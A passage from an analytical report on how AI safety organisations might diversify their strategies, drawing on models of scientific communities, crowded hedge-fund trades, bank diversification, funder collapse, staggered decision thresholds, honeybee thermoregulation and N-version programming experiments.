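All these models assume that people agree on what counts as success. Michelini and Osorio (2025), in *Can Scientific Communities Benefit from a Diversity of Standards?*, let each researcher score approaches differently, which they call evaluative diversity. For example, two climate scientists might rate the same climate model differently if one wants global averages and the other regional forecasts.

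In the model's standard setting, 30 researchers explore approaches made up of ten components. A diversity coefficient gives the chance that researchers disagree about the value of any component. When this coefficient was about 0.3 or higher, mixed communities could do better than uniform ones, but only if everyone was linked to everyone else and shared every approach they tried, including those they rejected. An approach that one researcher rejected was sometimes valuable to another, but when researchers shared only their favourite approaches or had few links, it often didn't reach the people who would have valued it.

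Mixed communities in this model do best when everyone shares everything, unlike the communities in Zollman's model. Their variety comes from their members' different standards, and communication lets each researcher use what the others discover. A group that wants to halt AI development might reject a monitoring technique as inadequate, while a group trying to make existing systems safer could use it immediately. Publishing discarded ideas and negative results is especially valuable in such a field.

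The benefit takes time to appear. Uniform communities did much better for roughly the first 30 to 40 of the simulation's 150 steps. Michelini and Osorio measure success by how satisfied researchers are on average, each by their own standards. This is reasonable for scientists with different legitimate goals, but less so for organisations trying to prevent the same disaster, since they could all be satisfied with their strategies and still fail.

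### When diversity lasts too long

Wu and O'Connor note that the mechanisms that help a community find a better answer generally also delay agreement. During that delay, patients in medicine continue to receive the worse treatment, and AI safety organisations continue to put money, staff and time into the worse strategy. If 10 of 20 equally capable groups stay with a strategy that achieves half as much per group as the better one, the field achieves a quarter less than it could have.

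Firm initial beliefs and limited communication both protect against early agreement, but together they can be too strong. In Zollman's 2010 version of the model, complete networks were the most reliable when members started with very firm beliefs, because members needed a lot of evidence to change their minds and could get it from everyone. Rings with equally stubborn members did worse because their members received too little evidence to overcome their initial beliefs, and many of these rings had still not reached agreement after 10,000 rounds. An AI safety field would risk the same result if it consisted of separate groups that were each committed to their own plan and mainly read their own members' work.

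Keeping a small reserve of groups on a minority strategy risks much less effort than an even split. If two of the 20 groups keep working on a strategy that turns out to be worthless, the field loses a tenth of its effort. If the strategy is better than the majority's, they will have evidence to show the others. But two groups produce evidence slowly, and the majority may dismiss it, as doctors dismissed the bacteria they kept finding in stomachs.

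## What do crowded trades and look-alike banks show about shared strategies?

Organisations with the same strategy can fail at the same time, even if each chose it sensibly. The best records of this come from finance. A crowded trade is an investment position held by so many similar investors that they harm one another when they exit it together.

### The funds that fell together in August 2007

*What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) investigates a week when some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds suffered losses far larger than any in their records. These funds used statistical models to choose hundreds of shares at a time. They bought shares their models predicted would do well and sold short about the same value of shares predicted to do badly. A fund sells short by borrowing shares and selling them, hoping to buy them back later for less. When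 the whole market moves, gains on one side should offset losses on the other, so investors expected these funds to be safe from most market turmoil.

On Tuesday 7 and Wednesday 8 August, the funds lost heavily while the wider stock market rose. In a draft of the paper, Khandani and Lo quote press reports that one Highbridge fund was down 18% for the month by Wednesday, and that Tykhe Capital's largest fund had lost about 20%. A Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week.

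Khandani and Lo suspect that the trouble began with a forced sale by a large investor that had lost money elsewhere, perhaps on loans linked to American mortgages. Such sales happen because of leverage, which means using borrowed money to hold positions worth more than one's own capital. Suppose a fund with $25 million of its own has bought $100 million of shares and sold short another $100 million, so its positions are worth eight times its capital. If it loses $2 million, only 1% of its positions, its capital falls by 8% to $23 million. If its lenders cap its positions at eight times its capital, it can now hold only $184 million and has to close $16 million of positions quickly, even if it thinks they are about to make money.

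To close its positions, the fund sells shares it owns and buys back shares it had sold short. This lowers the price of the shares it favoured and raises the price of those it had bet against. Any other fund with similar positions then loses on both sides, although nothing has changed at the companies. If the loss takes that fund past its borrowing limit, it has to close positions too.

Many funds held similar positions. Their managers had studied the same historical prices and found the same patterns, and many used the same few commercial risk models.

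Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' accounts, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day, the share of the portfolio placed in stock i is

wᵢ = −(Rᵢ − Rₘ)/N

where Rᵢ is the stock's return on the previous day, Rₘ is the average return of all the stocks and N is the number of stocks. A negative weight means selling short, so the strategy buys yesterday's losers and bets against yesterday's winners. The table shows its returns in the week of 6 August, with and without the amount of leverage in the example above.

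| Day | $1 of capital for each $1 bought and $1 sold short | $1 of capital for each $4 bought and $4 sold short |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |
| Sum for the week, including Monday | −0.43% | −1.72% |

By Thursday evening, the leveraged version had lost more than a quarter of its capital, but it regained most of that on Friday. The rebound is the strongest evidence for a forced sale, because prices would probably have stayed where they were if the models had stopped working or if investors had learned something bad about the companies. A fund that kept all its positions had a fairly ordinary week. But many managers had reduced theirs by Thursday. Selling was prudent for each of them, but together their sales deepened the losses, and they missed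 much of the recovery.

Khandani and Lo inferred the trigger from simulations. They warned that they might be "far off the mark", and noted that some people in the industry already knew what had happened but could not disclose it. In a follow-up, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2011) used records of individual transactions to revise their account, and found signs that funds had been closing similar positions since July. Their simulations pointed to 45 minutes of concentrated selling on 1 August and a longer wave on the morning of 6 August. Traders who normally take the other side of such sales also seemed to withdraw, starting on 8 August. Khandani and Lo still called these findings conjectures.

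The simulated strategy showed no sign of stress in August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management came close to collapse. By 2007, much more money was invested in strategies of this kind. The average fund in the two relevant categories had grown from $62 million in 1994 to $229 million. Competition had also reduced the simulated strategy's average daily return from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13%. To earn as much as in 1998, a fund would have needed positions worth almost nine times its capital, compared with twice its capital in 1998. A manager reassured by the strategy's performance in 1998 would have been relying on a test from when it had far fewer followers.

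### Why investors cannot see the crowd

Few managers knew how crowded their strategy had become. Stein (2009), in *Presidential Address*, argues that this is a general problem, because for many strategies an investor cannot know how many others are entering the same trade. An investor who buys a share because it seems underpriced can see the price rise as others buy it, and can stop when it is no longer a bargain. Stein is concerned with "unanchored" strategies, which have no such reference point. For example, an investor who buys whatever has recently risen may treat a price rise caused by others using the same strategy as a reason to buy more.

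Even specialists have trouble measuring a crowded trade after investors have left it. Aquilina, Lombardi and colleagues studied one such case for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, in *The market turbulence and carry trade unwind of August 2024* (2024). Investors had borrowed yen at low interest rates and put the money into currencies and assets that paid more. This "carry trade" earns small, steady profits while markets are calm but can lose a great deal when markets are turbulent.

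At the end of July 2024, Japan's central bank raised its interest rate, and on 2 August a slightly disappointing report on American jobs unsettled investors. The following Monday, Japan's main share index fell 12%. Lenders and clearing houses demanded more collateral, so investors sold whatever they could, and Bitcoin lost up to 20%. BIS's *Hedge fund exposure to the carry trade* (2024) noted that the selling was most widespread in markets where hedge funds' positions were more concentrated. By Friday the Japanese index had recovered most of the week's loss.

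Aquilina and colleagues tried several ways of measuring the size of the trade. Speculators' bets in yen futures came to about $14 billion, and hedge funds' bets in a less visible market to perhaps $160 billion. Yen loans to non-bank borrowers outside Japan came to about $250 billion, and a broader measure of lending to offshore centres exceeded $500 billion. These figures cover different things, and some include lending unrelated to the trade. The team settled on $250 billion as a rough estimate, which they thought was probably too low. An individual investor in July 2024 had far less information than these researchers did.

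### The regulator's dilemma

A bank can make itself safer by spreading its money over several kinds of asset. But if every bank spreads its money in the same way, a loss big enough to ruin one will ruin them all. Wagner, in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, shows that diversification can therefore reduce each bank's risk of failure while making a crisis of the whole system more likely. Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011), in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, describe the problem this creates for regulators: the assets each bank would like to hold are not the ones that best protect the system.

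Suppose there are two banks and two assets, A and B. The loss on each asset is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the two losses are independent. A bank fails if its loss exceeds 0.8. If one bank holds only A and the other only B, each fails 20% of the time, and both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time.

Now suppose each bank puts half its money in A and half in B. A bank fails if the two losses average more than 0.8, which means they add up to more than 1.6. Plot each possible pair of losses as a point in a square with sides of length 1, and the pairs that make the banks fail form a triangle in one corner with two sides of length 0.4. The chance of failure is the triangle's area, ½ × 0.4 × 0.4, or 8%. Each bank's chance of failing has dropped from 20% to 8%, but the banks now always fail together, so the chance of losing both has doubled from 4% to 8%.

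The table also includes a compromise in which each bank puts three-quarters of its money in its own main asset and a quarter in the other.

| How the banks invest | A given bank fails | Exactly one fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One asset each | 20% | 32% | 4% |
| Three-quarters in different main assets | 10.7% | 10.7% | 5.3% |
| Half in each asset | 8% | 0% | 8% |

The best arrangement depends on how bad it is to lose both banks. If that is only twice as bad as losing one, the even split is best because it causes the fewest failures on average. If it is more than eight times as bad, complete specialisation is better than the even split. The compromise is the best of the three when a double failure is between four and 16 times as bad as a single one. Wagner similarly concludes, in general terms, that full diversification is no longer desirable once joint failures carry extra costs,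 and that the best amount of diversification may be very small.

Banks have little reason to correct this themselves. Goodhart and Wagner (2012) point out in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* that a bank that becomes more like its peers raises the danger for all of them but bears only part of it. Its managers are also less likely to lose their jobs if other banks do badly too, the same incentive that makes research directors herd. Goodhart and Wagner would require banks to hold more capital if their profits or share prices move closely with those of other banks.

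The same reasoning applies to a field of organisations. Suppose 20 AI safety organisations each split their budget evenly between technical research and governance. Each looks prudent, and the field spends as much on each kind of work as it would if ten organisations did only research and ten did only governance. Suppose also that an organisation closes when the average setback across its budget exceeds 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a bad year brings a setback of 0.9 to research and 0.75 to governance, the average for a balanced organisation is 0.825, and all 20 close. If the organisations had specialised, the ten doing governance would have survived. In a milder year, with setbacks of 0.9 to research and 0.5 to governance, the ten research specialists would close but none of the balanced organisations would.

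A field is therefore not diverse if every organisation in it holds the same balanced portfolio. Its organisations probably chose the same balance because they share a view of what is likely to work, and if that view changes, they will all adjust their budgets in the same direction.

Portfolios can also depend on the same thing without looking alike, as hedge fund investors found in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Global hedge funds hammered by AI selloff this week* (2026) reports Goldman Sachs figures for funds that pick shares by studying companies, funds that follow computer models and funds that combine many strategies. From the start of the Covid pandemic to the end of 2025, all three kinds never lost more than 0.8% on the same day. In 2026 they did so on three days by mid-October. Bruno Schneller, whose firm invests in hedge funds, said that much of the industry had been "trading the same underlying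 theme", AI, in portfolios that looked very different on paper.

Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* (2026) lists October losses from about 2% at one large firm to 33% at a fund focused on AI. Some funds were protected, including Quantedge, which gained 7.2%. Unlike in 2007 and 2024, prices did not recover within days, and the Nasdaq 100 index fell another 6.4% in one day in early November. Forced selling was therefore probably only part of the cause, alongside doubts about interest rates and whether spending on AI would pay off.

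AI safety plans have also shared a hidden dependency, since the plan for an international halt to AI development and the plan to make AI safer without one both needed a cooperative US government.

### How far does the comparison hold?

The comparison with finance applies well to shared models in AI safety. Fund managers who used the same software got similar estimates of risk, and people who forecast AI progress rely on the same few charts and arguments. Goodhart and Wagner warn that regulators make banks more alike by promoting "best practice", and that banks using the same methods react to a shock in the same way. Grantmakers could make AI safety organisations more alike by asking every applicant to justify its plans with the same forecast.

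AI safety organisations can also crowd into the same strategy without knowing it, but they can do more about it than hedge funds can. If ten groups each decide in the same spring to open an office in Washington, they have no market price to alert them to the overlap. But the field is small and the groups have no commercial reason to hide their plans, so a few phone calls might reveal it. Shared assumptions behind different projects are harder to discover, because staff may never have written them down.

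The way selling spread in August 2007 has no close counterpart in research. When MIRI cut back its alignment work, other groups' results did not lose value. Continuing may even have become more useful, since fewer people remained to do the work. Damage to reputation spreads more like a fall in prices. If one group tells legislators that disaster is two years away and turns out to be wrong, the legislators may trust other groups with similar forecasts less, including groups that reasoned more carefully. The groups most similar to the one that was wrong would probably suffer most, as the most similar funds did in 2007.

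AI safety organisations also rarely borrow to pay for their work, so a disappointing year doesn't force them to abandon a strategy within days, and those with savings can take longer to decide. But the field has no equivalent of the rebound of 10 August, when share prices recovered partly because investors could profit by buying shares that had become too cheap. Nobody can make a quick profit by reviving a neglected research programme, and its former staff will have found other jobs by the time someone decides it was worth keeping.

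### The withdrawal of a common funder

Research and policy groups come closest to a forced sale when a funder they share withdraws. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, after customers rushed to take out money it did not have. The staff of its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many promised grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Groups that had already received money could not be sure of keeping it, because the bankruptcy's managers could try to recover it for FTX's creditors.

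In the collapse, groups with completely different strategies lost expected income in the same week because they shared a funder, whatever the quality of their research or policy work. They then had to look for replacement funding at the same time, mostly from the same few donors. Open Philanthropy, the largest of these, paused most new commitments on AI risk and related causes while it worked out how much more selective it would have to be. Lenders did something similar in August 2024, when they demanded more collateral just as investors were short of cash.

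Average losses understate this danger. Suppose 20 organisations each depend on one funder, and any funder has a 5% chance of collapsing in a given year. On average, one organisation a year will lose its income, whether they have separate funders or share one. If the funders are separate and collapse independently, more than four organisations will almost never lose their income in the same year. But if all 20 share a funder, they will all lose their income together in one year out of 20, on average, and none will in the other 19.

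The field survived the loss of the Future Fund, which was never its only large funder, and kept growing. The damage would have been much worse if Open Philanthropy had failed. A steep fall in AI shares could cause another shared shock in the coming years, since much of the money the field hopes to receive is in Anthropic shares.

An organisation that gives up a strategy because it has run out of money should say so. Khandani and Lo describe a similar practice among investors, who sometimes announce a large sale in advance to show that they are selling because they need cash, rather than because they know something bad about the asset. Buyers then have less reason to lower their offers. If several alignment groups had closed in early 2023 without explanation, others might have concluded that the research was failing.

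### Why one success can be enough

Trades and research also differ in who benefits from them. A profitable trading idea usually loses value when others learn of it, as the falling returns before 2007 show. Traders do benefit others somewhat, because someone who buys when everyone else wants to sell helps the market run smoothly. But a research finding can be useful to everyone who reads it. When Google DeepMind published its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, other teams could avoid repeating the work. Two groups working on the same problem can also check each other's results, so some crowding is useful in research.

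This difference can make joint failure matter more in AI safety than in banking. A bank that survives does little for the customers of one that fails. But if one organisation finds a reliable way to control advanced AI and companies adopt it, everyone is protected, including those who backed other approaches. If one success were enough in the two-bank example, only the last column of the table would matter. Both organisations would fail 4% of the time with separate strategies and 8% of the time with identical balanced ones, so specialisation would be better even though each organisation would fail more often.

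The opposite is true if the strategies depend on each other. An international limit on AI development would require both political agreement and technical methods for checking that countries comply. If one organisation works only on the agreement and the other only on the methods, and each fails 20% of the time, the plan fails 36% of the time. It would be much better for each organisation to do half of both jobs if they then failed together 8% of the time, as the balanced banks do. Before they diversify, members of a field therefore need to know whether their strategies are alternatives that could each succeed alone or parts of a single plan.

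## Would different switching thresholds protect the field against a wrong model?

When each of several strategies could succeed alone, a field can gain by spreading its organisations across them. One way to do this is for organisations to switch at different levels of confidence. The small model below estimates how much this would help and when it would stop helping. It is an illustration built for this question, not a result from the literature, and its numbers matter less than the reasons they rise and fall.

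### Ten organisations and two strategies

Ten equal organisations each choose between two strategies. Strategy A, such as drafting emergency legislation, helps only if timelines are short. Strategy B, such as a ten-year programme to train researchers, helps only if they are long. Let p be the probability of short timelines and x the share of organisations that choose A. The expected value of the field's work is

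p√x + (1 − p)√(1 − x)

The square roots represent diminishing returns, because the first organisations to adopt a strategy can pick the most useful tasks. If all ten organisations have chosen the strategy that turns out to matter, the field scores 1. If five have, it scores 0.71, and if one has, it scores 0.32.

Moving a little more effort to A adds value at the rate p/(2√x) and loses it on B at the rate (1 − p)/(2√(1 − x)). The split is best when the two rates are equal, which gives

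x = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

The value at the best split is √(p² + (1 − p)²). The table compares it with the value when all ten organisations share a threshold of 0.5 and have therefore all moved to A.

| Probability of short timelines | Best share on A | Value at the best share | Value if all ten are on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 69% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 84% | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 94% | 0.82 | 0.80 |
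| 0.9 | 99% | 0.91 | 0.90 |

When the probability of short timelines is 0.6, a field with a common threshold achieves a sixth less than it could, because every organisation switches on a modest lean towards short timelines. At 0.9 the loss nearly vanishes, because organisations that are justifiably very confident gain little from pursuing different strategies.

### Staggered thresholds

The organisations can get close to the best split without anyone assigning them to strategies if their thresholds differ. The first should move to A when the best share passes 5%, the second when it passes 15%, and so on up to 95%. Solving the formula for p gives the confidence at which each one moves.

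| Organisation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

At a confidence of 0.6, seven organisations are on A and three are on B. The field achieves 0.72, which matches the best split to two decimal places.

The eighth organisation can be right to stay on B even when it thinks short timelines are more likely than not. Seven others are already on A, so an eighth would add only 0.058 if timelines are short. Leaving B would lose 0.101 if they are long, because only two organisations would remain there. By the earlier rule that an organisation should switch when p is greater than L/(G + L), it should wait until its confidence in short timelines reaches about 63.5%. The ten organisations have the same beliefs and goals, and their thresholds differ only because each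 one's contribution depends on how many have already switched.

Staggered thresholds also mean that fewer organisations switch when confidence fluctuates. Forecasts of AI progress rose and then fell back more than once in 2025 and 2026. If confidence rises from 45% to 55% and then falls back, all ten organisations switch to A and back to B under a common threshold of 50%, but only two do under staggered thresholds. The model leaves out what organisations lose by switching, so it understates this advantage.

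### How honeybees avoid overreacting

Honeybee colonies use varied thresholds to control nest temperature. The young develop best at about 35°C. Workers cool the nest by fanning their wings and evaporating water, and warm it by huddling and working their flight muscles. Each worker starts without direction when the temperature passes her own threshold. That threshold depends partly on who her father was, and a queen normally mates with many males, so thresholds vary within a colony.

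*Honey bee nest thermoregulation* (Jones and colleagues, 2004) found that colonies with several fathers tend to keep steadier temperatures than colonies with one. *Genetische diversiteit belangrijk voor stabiele temperatuur van broednest* (Jones, 2005), a Dutch version for beekeepers, describes the experiments. The researchers inseminated the queens of four colonies with sperm from a single male and compared these colonies to four whose queens had mated naturally. They equalised the workers and brood across the colonies and recorded temperatures for four weeks. Both groups averaged 35°C, but the single-father nests ranged from 33.8 to 36.2°C, three times the range of the others, which stayed between 34.6 and 35.4°C. When the researchers heated the surroundings to 40°C for an hour, temperature swings were almost four times as large in the single-father nests as in the others.

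The proposed explanation is that workers with the same father have similar thresholds, so they all start fanning at about the same time, cool the nest too far, and then all start warming it. A third experiment gave this some support. The researchers slowly heated two colonies with five fathers each and used DNA tests to identify the fathers of the bees fanning at the entrance. In one colony, daughters of two of the fathers hardly took part, while daughters of two others were very active. The differences were smaller in the second colony.

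The two groups of queens differed in how they had mated as well as in how many males they had mated with, which weakens the comparison. *Modelling the role of intracolonial genetic diversity on regulation of brood temperature* (Graham, Myerscough and Jones, 2006) avoids this problem by simulating colonies with one or 15 father lines, and the single-line colonies were again less stable on average. The two studies share a lead researcher, so the simulation is stronger as evidence that the explanation could work than as independent confirmation that it is right.

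When a beehive gets too hot, the first bees to start fanning cool it within minutes, so the rest may never need to join in. *The Weak Worker Hypothesis* (Herman, Walton and Rueppell, 2025) describes this negative feedback as part of the standard threshold model, in which varied thresholds make a colony's response proportional to the disturbance. The feedback limits what AI safety organisations can learn from beehives, because an organisation's preparations for short timelines don't make the timelines longer.

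The bees also sense the right quantity, the temperature of the nest. If every bee in a colony felt the nest to be five degrees warmer than it was, the bees would still chill the brood, even with varied thresholds. The studies are therefore evidence that varied thresholds prevent overreaction to fluctuations, but not that they correct a shared misreading.

Herman and colleagues propose that bees' thresholds differ because the bees most vulnerable to a stress respond to it first. In their test, 42 bees that were among the first to fan died sooner at 48°C than 41 that were not fanning. The test used only two colonies, and they call it preliminary. Organisations' stakes also differ, so a field may already have some spread in its thresholds.

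### Thresholds that respond to other organisations

Staggered thresholds protect a field only if each threshold is a level of evidence. In sociology, however, a threshold is usually the number or proportion of other people who must act before a given person will, as in Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978).

With thresholds of this kind, an even spread is dangerous. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) explain Granovetter's example of a crowd of 100 people, each with a different threshold from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 acts first, which prompts the person with a threshold of 1, and so on until all 100 take part. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would act and nobody would follow.

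A field could not rely on such a gap in thresholds to stop a rush. Macy and Evtushenko repeated the simulation with people who sometimes act before their threshold is met or fail to act afterwards. A little of this randomness made the outcome depend much less on small gaps. It also started a wave of participation in some groups with too few people willing to go first.

If organisations treat each other's moves as evidence, thresholds based on confidence can turn into thresholds based on what other organisations do. Suppose the ten organisations are 20% confident in short timelines, which justifies one of them being on A. If each move adds ten percentage points to everyone's confidence, the first move raises it to 30% and the second organisation switches. That raises it to 40%, the third switches, and the chain continues until all ten have switched without any new information about AI. Staggered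 thresholds made this easier, since nobody would have moved at 20% under a common threshold of 50%.

Organisations can avoid this by applying their thresholds to their independent impressions, or by giving weight to a peer's move only to the extent that it reflects new evidence. They would still need to know how many others were pursuing each strategy, because that determines how useful one more organisation would be.

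### When everyone's confidence is wrong

So far, p has been both the probability the organisations believe and the probability the evidence supports. If their model is wrong, the two can differ. Suppose all ten assign short timelines a probability of 0.6, but a correct reading of the same evidence would give 0.4.

With a common threshold of 0.5, all ten organisations are on A and the field achieves only 0.40. With staggered thresholds, seven are on A and three on B, and the field achieves 0.66, not far below the 0.72 it could have achieved with correct beliefs. Staggered thresholds also do no harm if 0.6 was right, since the best split would then have three organisations on B anyway.

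A larger error removes the protection completely. If all ten organisations believe 0.9 when the correct figure is 0.3, their confidence exceeds even the highest threshold, 0.81. All ten therefore work on A, and the field achieves 0.30, as it would with a common threshold. Staggered thresholds help only when organisations still have some doubt, so they give no protection when a shared mistake has removed it.

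It would help to have a protected minority of organisations that stay on B however high the field's confidence rises. With two such organisations, the field achieves 0.58 in the same situation, almost twice as much. If the 0.9 was right, they lower the field's result from 0.90 to 0.85.

Let e be the chance that the error has happened. Keeping two organisations on B is better than keeping none when e × 0.28 is greater than (1 − e) × 0.05, that is, when e is above about 15%. The table gives the same calculation for minorities of other sizes.

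| Organisations kept on B | Value if 0.9 is right | Value if 0.3 is right | Better than none if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.30 | – |
| One | 0.89 | 0.51 | 7% |
| Two | 0.85 | 0.58 | 15% |
| Three | 0.81 | 0.63 | 22% |

The first organisation provides most of the protection. If it is certain to survive, adding a second is worthwhile only when the chance of error exceeds about 32%. But a lone organisation can lose its funder or director, which is a reason to keep two even when the chance of error is lower.

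A field can combine a protected minority with staggered thresholds by protecting the two organisations with the highest thresholds. They would stay on B anyway until confidence reached 0.70, so protecting them changes nothing before then.

| Arrangement | All believe 0.6 and are right | All believe 0.6, truth is 0.4 | All believe 0.9 and are right | All believe 0.9, truth is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
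| Common threshold of 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Staggered thresholds | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Common threshold, two stay on B | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Staggered thresholds, last two stay on B | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.58 |

Much of the benefit at 0.6 comes from having at least one organisation on B. If ten separate thresholds were too complicated, the field could get nearly all of the benefit by keeping two organisations on B.

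### Is the protected minority only a correction for overconfidence?

A sceptic could reply that the field needs no special rule if organisations honestly include the chance of model error in their probabilities. If they think there is a 15% chance that the right probability of short timelines is 0.3 and an 85% chance that it is 0.9, their overall probability is 0.81, and they should not have acted on 0.9.

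The arithmetic is right, but organisations would have to estimate the chance of an error that they can't see. They would probably use the shared model to do so, and its estimate of its own reliability may be wrong too. A protected minority works even if everyone in the majority is sincerely 99% confident, but somebody still has to decide how many organisations to protect and which strategy they should maintain. Nobody has measured how often a confident consensus in AI safety turns out to be badly wrong, so it isn't known whether the field passes the 15% test.

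The result also depends on the square roots, under which two organisations out of ten can do 45% of what the whole field could do. If returns diminished more slowly, with x and 1 − x raised to the power 0.8 instead of 0.5, two organisations would do only 28%. They would then be worth keeping on B only if the chance of error exceeded about 45%. With increasing returns, where a strategy achieves little until most of the field works on it, a small minority could be worth nothing. Before protecting a group, a field should therefore ask what two organisations could achieve on the neglected strategy. Two groups can sustain a line of theoretical research more easily than they can win an international treaty.

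The model also makes A worthless in one world and B worthless in the other. Forethought observed that many real strategies do some good in both. A wrong choice then does less harm, so insurance against it is worth less.

### Do separate teams make separate mistakes?

Having organisations that interpret evidence differently could also protect a field. Suppose seven of the ten use the popular model and believe 0.9, while three use another model and believe 0.3. With a common threshold of 0.5, seven choose A and three choose B. The field achieves 0.81 if the popular model is right and 0.63 if the other one is, the same as with a protected minority of three.

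However, the three dissenters are likely to behave differently from a protected minority. They work on B because they believe in it, so nobody has to persuade them to stay, and their arguments may expose the majority's mistake. But they will leave B if their own model implies that they should. If rising test scores lead both models to predict short timelines, the dissenters may switch soon after everyone else, when the field most needs them to stay.

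This protection depends on the organisations making different mistakes, and software engineers have tested whether working separately is enough to ensure that. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method can be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

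The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more of them failed together on 1,255 tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests. Eight programs failed at once on two tests.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one student forgot a case in which three points lie on a straight line. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several. Knight and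 Leveson thought none of the common faults came from the specification. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the typical misconceptions.

Knight and Leveson's experiment is strong evidence that people who never communicate can still make the same mistakes. Two AI safety organisations in different countries, with different funders and no shared staff, could likewise misread a test result in the same way. But the experiment used one small program with a known right answer, so its tenfold excess of joint failures is not an estimate of how strongly organisations' errors are correlated. Knight and Leveson also concluded only that diversity may help less than it would if errors were independent, not that it is useless.

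### What kind of difference helps?

AI coding agents have made the experiment easier to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to agents from five systems, using 23 AI models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

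Most of the shared failures came from one geometrical mistake. The programs had to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by several companies' agents. In 81 of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least one test, the two failed exactly the same tests.

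Voting still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, while groups of three that took a majority vote failed 131 times. One program failed 10,469 times, which was more than half of all the single programs' failures, but two better programs could outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, the same as the number of tests on which programs failed together within each language. Voting seems to have removed the mistakes peculiar to one program but not the mistake they shared, much as averaging many forecasts removes noise but not model error.

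Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared ways of making programs diverse. They asked 12 AI models to solve 224 programming problems in five languages, under three kinds of instructions, including one that asked for unconventional solutions. They then measured the gain from a majority vote of three programs as a share of the gain expected if the programs failed independently.

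| Source of the three programs | Share of the promised gain |
|---|---|
| One AI model | 27% |
| Different AI models | 44% |
| One kind of instructions | 41% |
| Different kinds of instructions | 44% |

Changing who did the work mattered much more than changing the instructions. If that holds for people, telling an organisation's staff to think unconventionally will add less diversity than consulting a group that learned elsewhere how to interpret evidence. But even the mixed groups got less than half of the expected gain. Failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem allows, and the arrival of very advanced AI would be an unusual case for everyone.

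Diversity did not make up for lower quality. The groups that came from one AI model gained less from voting than the mixed groups, but were still slightly more reliable overall, at 92% against 90%. Similarly, an organisation with a different but poor model of AI progress could make the field's choices worse.

Forecasting resembles the problem AI safety organisations face more closely than programming does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between pairs of models. By the formula for correlated opinions, the three count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. The exact figures are uncertain because the training data may have contained answers to some of the questions.

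All these comparisons depend on how much agreement we should expect under independence. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two AI models which both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than a simple calculation predicts, even if neither has influenced the other. The standard test in the software experiments treats every input as equally hard, so part of the excess agreement may reflect difficulty alone. This makes it harder to tell whether organisations copy one another, but it matters much less for protection, because a field whose members all fail on the same hard question is in trouble whether or not they copied.

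### Coordinated exploration

Research on artificial agents suggests how a group can explore several options while sharing everything it learns. In *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018) study teams of computer agents that learn by trial and error in the same environment. They argue that to explore efficiently, the agents must adapt to new information, commit to a line of investigation long enough for it to produce results, and divide the possibilities among themselves.

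One of their simulations isolates the need for diversity. Each agent chooses one of ten paths and learns its reward only at the end. In a common method, agents favour the path with the highest plausible reward. Because they share data and make the same calculations, they all choose the same path until they have learned enough about it, then all move to the next. A team of 100 agents that spread out from the start did as well on average as a team of 100,000 using this method.

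Another simulation tests the effect of commitment alone. Agents start in the middle of a line of 100 positions, with a large reward at one end and a large penalty at the other, and don't know which is which. Once any agent reaches either end, they all find out. Agents that guess again at random at every step keep turning round and almost never reach an end, however many of them there are. An organisation that changed its strategy with every new forecast would have the same problem.

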